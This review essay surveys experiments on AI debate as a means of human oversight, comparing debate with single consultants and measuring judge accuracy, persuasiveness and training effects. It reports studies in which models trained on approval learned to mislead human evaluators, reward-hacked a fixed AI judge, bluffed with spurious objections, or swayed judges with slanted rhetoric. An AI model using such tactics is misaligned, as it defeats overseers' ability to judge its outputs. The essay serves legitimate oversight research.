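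Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then gave a new verdict. Judges could ask questions during the rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants, and had reference sources to cite. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges' views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
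|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The improvements reported in the abstract, 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics, are debate's final lead over consultancy in percentage points. From before to after the debate, accuracy rose by about the same amount in both groups, 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for sceptics. The lead is larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made their verdicts less accurate.

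Even that contrast is uncertain. Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate's advantage over consultancy differs between the two groups, using a statistical model that accounts for each person judging several claims, and got a p-value of 0.13. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if only chance were at work, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.) For the sceptics' 4.7-point lead, the first version of the paper gives two p-values, below 0.01 in a figure caption and 0.2 in the text. The one in the text must be closer to correct, because a simple comparison of 69.0% of 216 verdicts with 64.3% of 221 gives about 0.3.

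The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges assessing climate claims and reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably closer to 4, and the result seems to hold more weakly there.

The sceptics began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general scepticism about COVID-19 science evidently did little to stop them from judging these particular claims correctly. The experiment shows that debate can help people who disagree with the scientific mainstream, but it is a weak test of whether debate can help people whose views lead them to the wrong answer.

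### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro and colleagues tested that more directly. They chose ten developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers, and first asked each participant a general question about one of them. One question was whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They labelled participants who answered correctly "grounded" and the rest "erroneous". They then asked a more specific question, whose wrong answer was consistent with the wrong answer to the general question. In the aircraft example, participants had to say whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, or funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable.

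Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific question, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The debater for the correct answer said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the United States had banned civil supersonic flight in 1973. The other replied that one cannot ban something that does not functionally exist. Participants read the finished transcript, without asking questions, and gave a second verdict.

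The experiment had 507 participants, but the main results for single judges come from much smaller groups. Ninety-two people read a debate and answered the same question again, 80 questioned a consultant, and 89 read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Each person judged only once.

The 92 debate judges went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. Nineteen changed from a wrong verdict to a right one, and four changed the other way. The improvement has a p-value of 0.028 after Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. The 80 consultancy judges went from 51.3% to 48.8% correct, with 16 changing to a right verdict and 18 changing to a wrong one.

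These figures show that judges improved, but not that they became more accurate than someone guessing. They gave 53 right verdicts out of 92 after the debate, or 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who guessed 92 times would be at least that far from 50% about 18% of the time. With so few judges, the true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%.

Another 232 participants read a debate and gave a verdict on their own before joining a group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one set of 127, and from 50.5% to 54.3% in a set of 105 who later talked with AI models. Adding these to the original 92 gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The margin of error on the second figure is about 5 points either way, so the judges did better than guessing. The combined gain of 10 points is probably a better estimate than the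 original 16, because the 92 had an unusually low starting point.

The measure of accuracy is also weak because Carro and colleagues wrote the right and wrong statements themselves from reliable sources, and no subject experts checked them. They recruited about 690 people and dropped those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, so the results apply to reasonably attentive readers.

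### Whether the benefit carries over to another question

One of the 89 people who answered a different question after the debate might have read about American policy on supersonic flight, then had to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. In this group, 50.6% answered the first question correctly before the debate, and 58.4% answered the second correctly afterwards. The second figure is not reliably above 50%, and the two are only loosely comparable because one question may have been easier.

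Carro and colleagues infer that the benefit of debate carries over, since this group ended up within a point of the group that answered the same question twice. But the confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the results are compatible with both full transfer and none.

The carryover here would also be fairly narrow. The debaters had instructions to argue in line with a general position throughout, so someone reading a debate about policy in the 1970s also learns that Concorde existed and flew passengers. They can use that fact on the question about the accident without having become better at judging arguments.

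### What a second debater changes

The published percentages are precise enough to calculate how many verdicts judges corrected and reversed in each condition. The correction rates below are shares of the verdicts that were wrong at the start, and the reversal rates are shares of those that were right.

| | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts reversed | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
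| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) | 63% → 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 41% → 58% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 51% → 49% |

Debate had an advantage over consultancy mainly because fewer judges were talked out of the right answer. In both experiments, judges corrected their mistakes about as often with a single consultant as with a debate. But they gave up a correct verdict half as often after a debate in one experiment and a quarter as often in the other. The second experiment compared groups of only 38 and 41 people.

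The consultancies on COVID-19 claims also show how readily people follow an unopposed consultant. Consultants who were right won over 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, and consultants who were wrong won over 51% of the judges who had started out right. In debates, the corresponding figures were 45% and 15%. Judges were therefore harder to persuade in debates, and the proportional drop was much larger for persuasion toward the wrong answer.

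If the verdict were used to reward an AI in training, the AI would have had much more to gain from being right in the debates than in the consultancies, though part of the difference arises because only one debater can win. Across all the consultancies, the judge sided with the consultant about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 63% of the time when the consultant was wrong. That gives honesty an advantage of about 0.29 on the measure proposed by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, using shares of verdicts in place of the judge's probabilities. In the debates, the truthful side won 70% of the time and the other side 30%, an advantage of about 0.85.

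Consultancy is still an easy baseline to beat. Comparing verdicts before and after a debate is a better test of whether debate helps at all, but people who spend ten minutes on a question may improve a little just by thinking again. Judges in consultancy also spent time on the question and did not improve overall, which partly controls for this. It is a poor control, though, because half of them spent that time with somebody who was trying to mislead them.

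In the experiment on unfamiliar science, the debate group also started with lower accuracy than the consultancy group. The debate group finished at 57.6% and the consultancy group at 48.8%, which is not a reliable difference (p is about 0.24). If the debate group had started at 51.3%, as the consultancy group did, it would have finished at about 63%, assuming its correction and reversal rates stayed the same. So the difference between the two procedures is probably larger than these results show.

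### How sure the judges became

A judge can become more accurate and still be too confident. Carro and colleagues asked judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after a debate. It rose from 57 to 73 after a consultancy, in which judges heard from a single adviser, even though their accuracy did not improve.

Rahman and colleagues also found judges overconfident after both procedures, but less so after debates. They compared Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a judge's confidence, expressed as a probability, and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25, so debate judges did only slightly better than that and consultancy judges did much worse.

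Those scores may slightly understate how well the judges did. The judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and someone who was guessing might have entered 0 or 20, when the equivalent probability would be 50%. The comparison between the two procedures is more reliable than either score because both used the same scale.

Judges were still more accurate when they were highly confident after a debate. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, Carro and colleagues found that 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Only 28% of verdicts reached that level, so a supervisor who acted on them alone would make fewer mistakes but would have to decide most cases another way.

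People who began unsure were also easier to correct. In the COVID-19 debates, judges with low initial confidence corrected 62% of their wrong verdicts, compared with 33% for judges with strong initial confidence. The two groups abandoned right verdicts at similar rates, 12% and 13% respectively. On unfamiliar science, people who started less sure gained about 4 points more than the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, debate helps most when judges aren't strongly committed to an answer, which is more encouraging for technical questions than for political ones.

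### Where the gains come from

Debaters may simply tell judges things the judges did not know. This information gap is clearest in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, where the judge could see the story only through quotations. It also existed in the COVID-19 debates, where the advisers had reference sources to cite. Two AI models rated the transcripts, and each detected the use of conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates, far more often than appeals to emotion or stories. In the debate on supersonic flight, nobody gave the debaters a source, but Claude Opus 4.5 had presumably learned about Concorde in training. A reader who had not heard of Concorde learned the decisive fact from one paragraph.

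The AI judges tested by Carro and colleagues offer some indirect support for this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of the questions correctly before the debate and 79% after it, though the drop could be due to chance. When the researchers did not alter the models' beliefs, only GPT-5.2 of the five commercial models improved reliably, from 85% to 90%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies something the judge lacks, and these models probably already knew most of the facts. But AI models and people differ in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

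If debate helped judges only by giving them information, they would do as well or better with an AI's list of the relevant facts. Debate would be useful only because competition between the debaters makes it hard to leave facts out. That would still help people oversee an AI that might hide evidence, but it would not mean that they had judged the arguments well.

Debate might instead help judges scrutinize arguments. Even if a judge has had all the evidence from the start, a rebuttal can show that a quotation comes too early in a story to matter, or that a statistic does not support the conclusion. The people who proposed debate hoped it would work this way. The low rate of reversals is consistent with this explanation, since judges seem to have used one side's arguments to resist the other's. But it is equally consistent with debate helping by giving judges information, because a debater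 who supplies a missing fact protects the judge in the same way.

The remaining possible explanation is that a debate just makes people unsure of what they thought, so they partly go back to guessing. A group that starts well below 50% would then become more accurate without anyone having recognised a better argument. This would not easily explain the COVID-19 results, because those judges began at 63% and guessing more would have made them less accurate. To become more accurate, they had to correct wrong verdicts at more than 1.7 times the rate at which they reversed right ones, and they did so at nearly three times the rate.

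The explanation is better supported on unfamiliar science. Of the 324 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 143 started with the wrong general belief. They corrected 34 of their 103 wrong verdicts (33%) and reversed 11 of their 40 right ones (28%), a net gain of 23 right verdicts. If they had changed the same number of verdicts at random, they would have gained about 20. Almost all of their gain would therefore have come from starting with more wrong verdicts than right ones. After the debate, 44% of their verdicts were right, which is still worse than guessing.

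The other 181, whose general belief was right, did much better. They corrected 38% of their wrong verdicts and reversed 12% of their right ones, which raised their accuracy from 65% to 70%. Changing verdicts at random would have lowered it. But a right general belief also points towards the right answer on the specific question, so some of these people may only have brought their verdict into line with what they already believed. All these groups are small, especially the 40 people who began with a wrong general belief and a right verdict. The safest reading is that debate helped, but people with the wrong general belief benefited less from the quality of the arguments than their 16-point gain suggests.

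### Experiments that could separate the explanations

To measure how much the information in a debate helps, researchers could give some judges the same quotations and facts without the arguments. If those judges did as well as the ones who read the debate, the arguments would have added nothing. Researchers could also let judges read the whole text before the debate, so that any further gain would have to come from pointing out what they had overlooked or misunderstood. Parrish and colleagues made a comparison close to the first in their single-turn experiment, and found that snippets of the text selected by people made judges more accurate, whereas written explanations for the opposing answers did not. This suggests that information helps more than argument, although a single turn leaves little room for scrutiny. The experiments with longer debates described above include neither comparison.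 According to Carro and colleagues, experiments with AI judges have found that debate has no consistent benefit over answering directly when there is no information gap between debaters and judge. That is a reason to doubt that scrutiny accounts for most of the human gains.

A drift towards guessing is easier to detect. Researchers need verdicts before and after the debate from enough people who start right and enough who start wrong to compare how often each group changes its mind. Both recent experiments collect such verdicts. The design of Michael and colleagues is less suited to this comparison, because their judges usually had no opinion about the story before the debate.

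Testing whether training makes judges more accurate would require a different kind of experiment. The participants studied by Carro and colleagues each read one debate, so their second verdicts show how much that debate helped them with the question at hand, but not whether they would judge the next debate better or be more accurate on their own. The 68 people in the COVID-19 experiment each judged several debates, but the main results compare verdicts before and after a debate, not performance on the first debate and the last. Michael and colleagues gave their judges feedback, but the same people were also practising as debaters, and no comparison group spent the same amount of time on the questions without debating.

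A proper test would randomly assign people either to practise judging debates, seeing the correct answer after each one, or to spend the same amount of time studying the same questions without debates. Both groups would then judge debates on new subjects and answer some questions without a debate. If practice improved only the verdicts on debates, people would have learned how to use debates. If it improved answers to the questions without debates, their own judgement would have improved.

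## Do judges stay accurate when debaters become more persuasive?

The debaters in the two most recent experiments with human judges were ordinary commercial AI models. If developers used debate for oversight, they would reward a model for winning, and it would probably become more and more persuasive. Judges would become more accurate only if this training helped the debater with the correct answer more than the debater with the wrong one. That has usually happened with AI judges in debates about a hidden text. There is much less evidence from human judges, and in one 2026 experiment their verdicts depended more on rhetoric than on which debater was right.

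### Rating how persuasive a debater is

Khan and colleagues rated AI debaters with the Elo system, which is best known from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a debater with a 200-point lead has a 76% chance. The ratings came from a tournament between 20 debaters built on four AI models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Calculating them doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A model trained to win debates would be optimized for much the same measure.

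Khan and colleagues also gave each debater one rating for the debates in which it had the correct answer and another for those in which it had the wrong one. When a debater meets a copy of itself, only the gap between those two ratings matters:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

If a debater is rated 100 when it argues for the correct answer and −100 when it argues for the wrong one, a judge watching it debate itself would be right 76% of the time. If the debater then gained 300 points on both sides, it would win far more debates against other models, but the judge would still be right 76% of the time. A debater can therefore become more persuasive without making the judge more accurate, although the two can also rise together.

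### Debaters selected for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without retraining them. A debater wrote several versions of each argument, and a second AI model picked the one it rated most likely to convince a judge. The debates were about stories that the judge could not read.

Debaters with higher ratings had wider gaps because they had improved on both sides, but more when arguing for the correct answer. On a new set of questions, the AI judge was also more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, as were two other AI judges. When consultants became more persuasive, however, the judge became less accurate, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer improved the most. Khan and colleagues suggest that commercial models already argue well for correct answers and so have more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

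The better debaters used more verified quotations from the story, which partly explains their success. In a separate test with an AI judge, accuracy was highest when the debaters could only quote, lower when they could quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. Persuading the judge in these debates depended largely on finding the right passage, and the correct answer usually has better passages to support it. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story that fits it.

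### Where the human judges went wrong

Khan and colleagues also had 21 people judge debates and consultancies by their most persuasive model. They had picked these judges from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. The judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Asking the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy.

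The judges got 161 of 953 verdicts wrong. They were wrong in 12% of the debates and 22% of the consultancies. For each wrong verdict, Khan and colleagues read the transcript and the judge's explanation and recorded what had contributed to the mistake. A mistake could have several causes.

| What contributed to the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The side with the correct answer chose its quotations badly | 67% | 13% |
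| The correct debater did not answer the opponent properly | 26% | – |
| Quotations could not easily show that the answer was correct | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread something or overlooked evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The judge could not get the key evidence out of a wrong consultant | – | 74% |
| The judge trusted a wrong consultant who had no plausible evidence | – | 14% |

Bad logic contributed to only 2% of the judges' mistakes in debates. In most cases, the debater with the correct answer had argued badly. Khan and colleagues conclude that better debaters would make human judges more accurate. But they knew the right answers when they did this analysis, which makes it easy to find a quotation that should have settled the matter. A more skilled opponent would also have chosen better quotations for the wrong answer, so the table does not show that more skill on both sides would help.

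The more direct test is to give people debaters of different strength. Khan and colleagues did this once, with two weaker debaters on 32 other questions. The main debater had a rating of 141, and the weaker ones had ratings of 79 and −60. People judged the weaker models' debates less accurately, as the theory predicts. However, the two weaker debaters produced very similar results despite the 139-point gap between them. The ratings came from AI judges and evidently did not measure very well what persuades people. The researchers also varied the prompts and the amount of selection for persuasiveness across seven rounds of human judging with GPT-4 debaters, including the main round. Accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%, but the questions debated changed from round to round, which could have hidden a trend as easily as created one.

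The claim that persuasive debaters make human judges more accurate rests on a comparison of three debaters on different questions. The more detailed trend comes from AI judges.

### Debaters trained to win

Selecting the best of several arguments is a mild form of pressure because it does not change the model. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model by having it debate copies of itself and reinforcing the speeches that did best with the judge. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments. The debates were again about stories hidden from the judge.

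During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a small gain but one very unlikely to be due to chance on 433 questions. Training consultants in the same way also made them more persuasive, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

Debaters and consultants also learned different habits in training. The final debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as the initial one. The final consultant seems to have quoted less than before, and it mostly repeated itself in its second speech. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to another AI judge that had not been used in training. The two judges' preferences among debaters agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), but their preferences among consultants agreed much less (0.51), apparently because the consultants had learned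 what worked on the first judge in particular.

The opponent does not seem to have helped by refuting anything. Arnesen and colleagues compared four arrangements:

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, for either answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

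Judges were nine points more accurate with a debate than with a single consultant. Seven of those points came from hearing a case for each answer, which two consultants could provide without seeing each other's speeches. Debates with one speech per side, which leave no room for rebuttals, helped judges about as much as debates with two. In these experiments, judges benefited mainly from comparing two sets of quotations, not from seeing lies exposed.

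The gains were smaller still outside reading comprehension. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. More persuasive debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate when they could read a text that the judge could not. When the judge had the same information, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and accuracy hardly changed. Selecting the best of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's persuasiveness rating without reliably raising the judge's accuracy. These ratings came from opening arguments only, so they did not measure skill at rebuttal.

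### When approval rises and correctness does not

Earlier work with human debaters had been less encouraging. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 on how people could get correct answers from experts in subjects they did not know. Arnesen and colleagues count it among the negative results for debate between people. Debates between people also exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, whose flaw nobody can find. However, Michael and colleagues later got good results with skilled human debaters.

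*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) offers a warning about what persuasion can become when a model is trained on people's approval, with no opponent. It compares a model's answers before and after this training, on programming problems and questions about long texts. People recruited from universities and a freelancing site judged whether the answers were correct, and a computer could check them. The paper separately measures how often the answers were correct and how often people thought they were, two things that usually get mixed up.

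The training raised people's approval by more than the answers had improved, and people accepted more of the wrong answers. The researchers counted accepted errors only on questions that the model had answered wrongly both before and after training, so the increase did not merely reflect a change in which questions the model got wrong. This resembles the result for the consultants that became more persuasive without helping the judge, except that here the judges were people.

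### Slanted rhetoric in front of people

Supporters of debate hope that an opponent will keep a persuasive debater from misleading the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway people even when they hear both sides. Each of 369 participants read one AI debate about a detective story. The debaters accused different suspects, and one of them was right. Participants could not read the story itself, and they got a small bonus for picking the true culprit.

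In most of the debates, one side used one of four kinds of slanted rhetoric: technical jargon, unnecessary length, fallacies, or constant reference back to its own opening account. That side was right half of the time. The first speaker won 67% of verdicts when it used slanted rhetoric and 50% when its opponent did. Slant therefore shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points, half of that difference (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four kinds seemed to help by 7 to 11 points, but the groups were too small to show that any one of them worked.

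The effect is less clear-cut when compared with the verdicts of the 72 people who read a debate without slant. The first speaker won 71% of those verdicts. Slant didn't raise the first speaker's share, but it raised the second speaker's by 21 points. The 71% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so slant may still help both sides about equally, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

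A more worrying result is that being right barely helped a side win. The side accusing the real culprit won 51% of verdicts in debates without slant and 52% in debates with it, while the slanted side won 59%. An AI rewarded with these verdicts would have gained much more by slanting its speeches than by being right.

#### Noticing the slant

After giving their verdict, participants said whether they had noticed biased debating. In the slanted debates, 55% said they had, compared with 49% in the debates without slant. Treating these figures as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 0.17, with a standard error of about the same size. As a group, the judges could barely tell slanted debates from ordinary ones, if they could at all.

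Of the people who read a slanted debate, 30% correctly identified the slanted side. They had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising bias may lead people to discount an argument. But participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so rejecting a debater could just as easily have led them to call that debater biased.

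Those who identified the slanted side were also no more accurate, at 52% against 51%. This would be expected even if they had truly recognised it, because the slanted side was right half of the time, so a judge who always rejected it would have been right in 50% of these debates. In this experiment, spotting a rhetorical trick was no help in working out who committed the crime, and a person trained to notice such tricks would need another way to find the correct answer. In a real debate, slant might be a useful clue if dishonest debaters used it more than honest ones, but training that rewards both sides for winning gives honest debaters a reason to use it too.

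#### Experience

Liu and colleagues asked participants how much experience they had judging and taking part in debates. Neither kind of experience predicted accuracy or consistently protected against slant. Familiarity with the kind of slant in the debate made no difference to how often people followed it. People who knew detective stories well were right less often than those who did not (42% against 58%), but the difference was barely statistically significant and came from one of many comparisons.

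These results are weak evidence against the idea that experience in argument makes somebody a good judge. Participants rated their own experience, which nobody checked, and each gave only one verdict. More importantly, the group as a whole did no better than guessing, so the debates may have contained too little usable evidence for even a skilled judge to do better.

Even the 107 people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

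#### The order of speakers

Judges were right in 63% of debates when the truthful side spoke first and in 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a substantial order effect, but judges may just have found one pair of stories harder. The study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two.

A different calculation gives some support for an order effect. The first speaker won 63% of verdicts when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, so judges favored the first speaker in both pairs of stories. Researchers would have to run every story in both orders to confirm this. Khan and colleagues found little sign that position mattered to people reading debates about hidden stories, but their debaters wrote each round at the same time, so neither had the advantage of speaking first.

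#### What the experiment leaves open

Liu and colleagues kept a slanted debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models in favour of the slanted side and turned none of them against it. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of speeches selected for persuasiveness, and slanted speeches in general might have less effect. But nobody had trained the debaters against human judges, and such training could produce more effective rhetoric.

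The opponent's speeches were also the same whether or not the other side used slant, and no debater told the judge that the other was padding a weak case or had committed a fallacy. The experiment shows that hearing a second side is not enough to neutralise rhetoric, but it doesn't test what happens when the second side responds to it.

### Training against an AI judge in 2026

In debate training, the opponent responds and both sides keep adapting. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge's verdict was its reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose the more often the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed fixed throughout training, and the researchers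 used the known answers only to measure the results.

Without the critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while the accuracy of its solutions collapsed. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who is guessing, fell steadily. With the critic, this correlation stayed stable for much longer, and the accuracy of the solutions did not collapse.

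At their peak, the solutions were right 74.7% of the time with debate and 72.6% without. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra percentage points. On tasks without known answers, developers couldn't tell when a model had passed its peak, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

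The stability depended on restricting the critic to short replies. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge's flaws unless developers restrict them. But some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the limits can keep the critic from explaining them fully.

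Even with limits, the critic did not become honest. It conceded often at the start of training and rarely at the end, with or without instructions to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections pointed to real gaps in the reasoning, and others were quibbles. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began bluffing and easily swayed the judge. Letting the model reply to the critic partly made up for the loss.

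So the exchange kept the solutions good without making every speech truthful, possibly because solving the problem correctly was still the easiest way to win, since a correct solution gives the critic less to attack. Kenton and colleagues do not claim to know why. They also describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier problems. There, the solutions improved, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The same kind of training can evidently improve the model's answers while making the judge's verdicts less accurate.

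### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

Most of the evidence that judges stay accurate when debaters become more persuasive comes from AI judges. They are cheap enough to use for thousands of debates, and in some respects they behave like people. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, both AI and human judges were more accurate with debates than with consultancies. The speeches that Liu and colleagues screened on AI models also moved people in the same direction as the models. However, the study had no unscreened speeches for comparison, so it can't show whether the screening helped to find speeches that move people.

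The differences between AI and human judges matter more for this question, because a debater learns to exploit its judge's particular weaknesses. On the same transcripts, the AI judge that Khan and colleagues tested was overconfident, while people were slightly underconfident. AI judges also favored answers in a certain position more strongly than people did. People were more accurate overall.

The detective stories allow a rough comparison of which debates mislead people and which mislead AI models. The figures for people cover the 242 who explained their verdicts, and the figures for AI models cover the six models Liu and colleagues used for screening, across all versions of each story.

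| Story | People right | AI models right |
|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | 72% | 51% |
| The diamond necklace | 66% | 34% |
| The leprechaun's trophy | 51% | 71% |
| The missing briefcase | 29% | 56% |

People did best on the two stories on which the AI judges did worst. Four stories are far too few to estimate how well human and AI judges agree, but they show that a debate AI judges get right can still fool most people. Liu and colleagues had planned to compare human and AI judges but left the comparison out.

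Training an AI judge on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did, should narrow the difference between AI and human judges. It probably works less well once debaters have learned new tactics, because the human verdicts come from older debates. Neither study led by Kenton used human judges, and the 2024 one describes people's ability to follow and judge the arguments of superhuman AI as a key uncertainty. The 2026 study adds that developers may in practice use an older model to judge a newer one. The results apply more directly to that use than to human judges, because the AI judge is no longer standing in for a person.

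### When persuasiveness and truth move together

The Elo formula helps to compare the hidden stories with the detective stories. Human judges with an accuracy of 88%, as in the debates by Khan and colleagues, correspond to an advantage for the truth of about 346 points. The slant in the detective stories was worth about 64 points on the same scale. If slant of that strength helped the wrong side in a debate about a hidden story, accuracy would fall from 88% to about 84%. On a question where the truth had no advantage, it would fall from 50% to 41%. (This assumes that slant would have the same effect on the odds in both settings, which nobody has tested.)

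Rhetoric does limited damage when the true answer starts with a large advantage, as it did when debaters could show the judge evidence that settled the question. Verified quotations provide such evidence in debates about a story. Practice in finding better quotations also favours the side that has more of them to find. By contrast, a tactic like padding works equally well for either answer, so practising it raises both sides' ratings without changing the gap between them. As Arnesen and colleagues point out, rewarding a tactic whose appeal is unrelated to the truth should not make the judge more accurate.

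An opponent also helps, but only if it is about as skilled as the debater it faces. These experiments usually measure accuracy in debates between copies of the same model, which keeps the contest even. A 346-point lead in general skill for the wrong side would cancel the entire advantage that the truth had with human judges in debates about the hidden stories. Developers can avoid such a mismatch by using one model for both roles, but the first runs by Kenton and colleagues in 2026 still became lopsided because the critic's role made it easier to exploit the judge.

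The detective debates also had a hidden text whose facts both debaters had to keep to, but the judges received no quotations marked as genuine and could not ask questions. Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Nearly all of that difference comes from the diamond necklace story, where heel marks pointed to the thief and 85% of those who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. A concrete clue helped when it was the one that settled the case. Judges who trusted such clues still sided with the slanted debater 69% of the time.

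## Does teaching people to find flaws make them more accurate or more suspicious?

Courses in critical thinking aim to teach people about flaws that weaken an argument, unlike the slanted rhetoric in the detective debates, which was no clue to who was right. The best evidence that this can work comes from a field experiment with 397 university students. After a semester, the trained students were far more critical of bad arguments and only slightly more critical of good ones. Shorter training against misinformation has had weaker and more disputed effects, and some of it may mainly make people doubt whatever they read.

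Studies of training often cannot distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion, because they test people only on flawed material.

### A course tested on sound arguments

*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway) compared 113 students in two critical thinking classes with 284 students in other introductory philosophy classes at the same American university. The critical thinking classes taught five rules, including not to infer a cause from a correlation alone, not to count money already spent as a reason to continue, and not to judge an option without looking at the alternatives.

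The teaching began with easy cases, such as someone who eats a candy bar, develops acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Most students see the flaw at once, and the teacher asked them to commit to the general rule, which came with a rhyme: "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls." For the rest of the semester, they practised on harder cases, like whether capital punishment works, where their opinions might keep them from noticing that the rule applied. When they missed it, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

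At the start and end of the semester, both groups rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (very strong reason). In one question, crime in Moldova fell by 3% in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had reduced crime. This is a weak argument, because crime might have fallen anyway. Another question added that crime fell by only 1% in similar countries without such a law, which gives the conclusion some support. A second pair of questions asked about turning down a contract because it would lose $50,000. The loss alone is a poor reason to turn it down, because every alternative might be worse, but it is a good reason in the version where another contract would make a profit.

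In the table, the gap is the rating of the sound argument minus the rating of the flawed one.

| | Flawed argument, before → after | Sound argument, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime law, trained students | 4.34 → 2.73 | 4.21 → 3.97 | −0.13 → 1.24 |
| Crime law, untrained students | 4.54 → 4.65 | 4.15 → 4.24 | −0.39 → −0.41 |
| Contract, trained students | 5.38 → 2.24 | 6.10 → 5.88 | 0.72 → 3.64 |
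| Contract, untrained students | 5.38 → 5.65 | 6.17 → 6.12 | 0.79 → 0.47 |

Before the course, students in both groups rated the flawed argument about crime slightly stronger than the sound one, so the comparison with other countries evidently did not convince them. By the end, only the trained students could tell the two apart. Dividing the gap between the ratings of the sound and flawed arguments by the spread of the ratings gives a rough equivalent of d′, the measure of sensitivity. For the trained students, this measure rose from about −0.1 to 0.8 on the crime law and from 0.4 to 2.1 on the contract.

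Compared with the change in the untrained group, the trained students' ratings of the sound arguments fell by 0.33 points on the crime law and 0.17 on the contract, though neither difference is statistically reliable. By the same comparison, their ratings of the flawed arguments fell by 1.72 points on the crime law and 3.41 on the contract. If the drop for sound arguments measures general suspicion, suspicion accounts for about a fifth of the drop for the flawed crime argument and a twentieth of the drop for the flawed contract argument.

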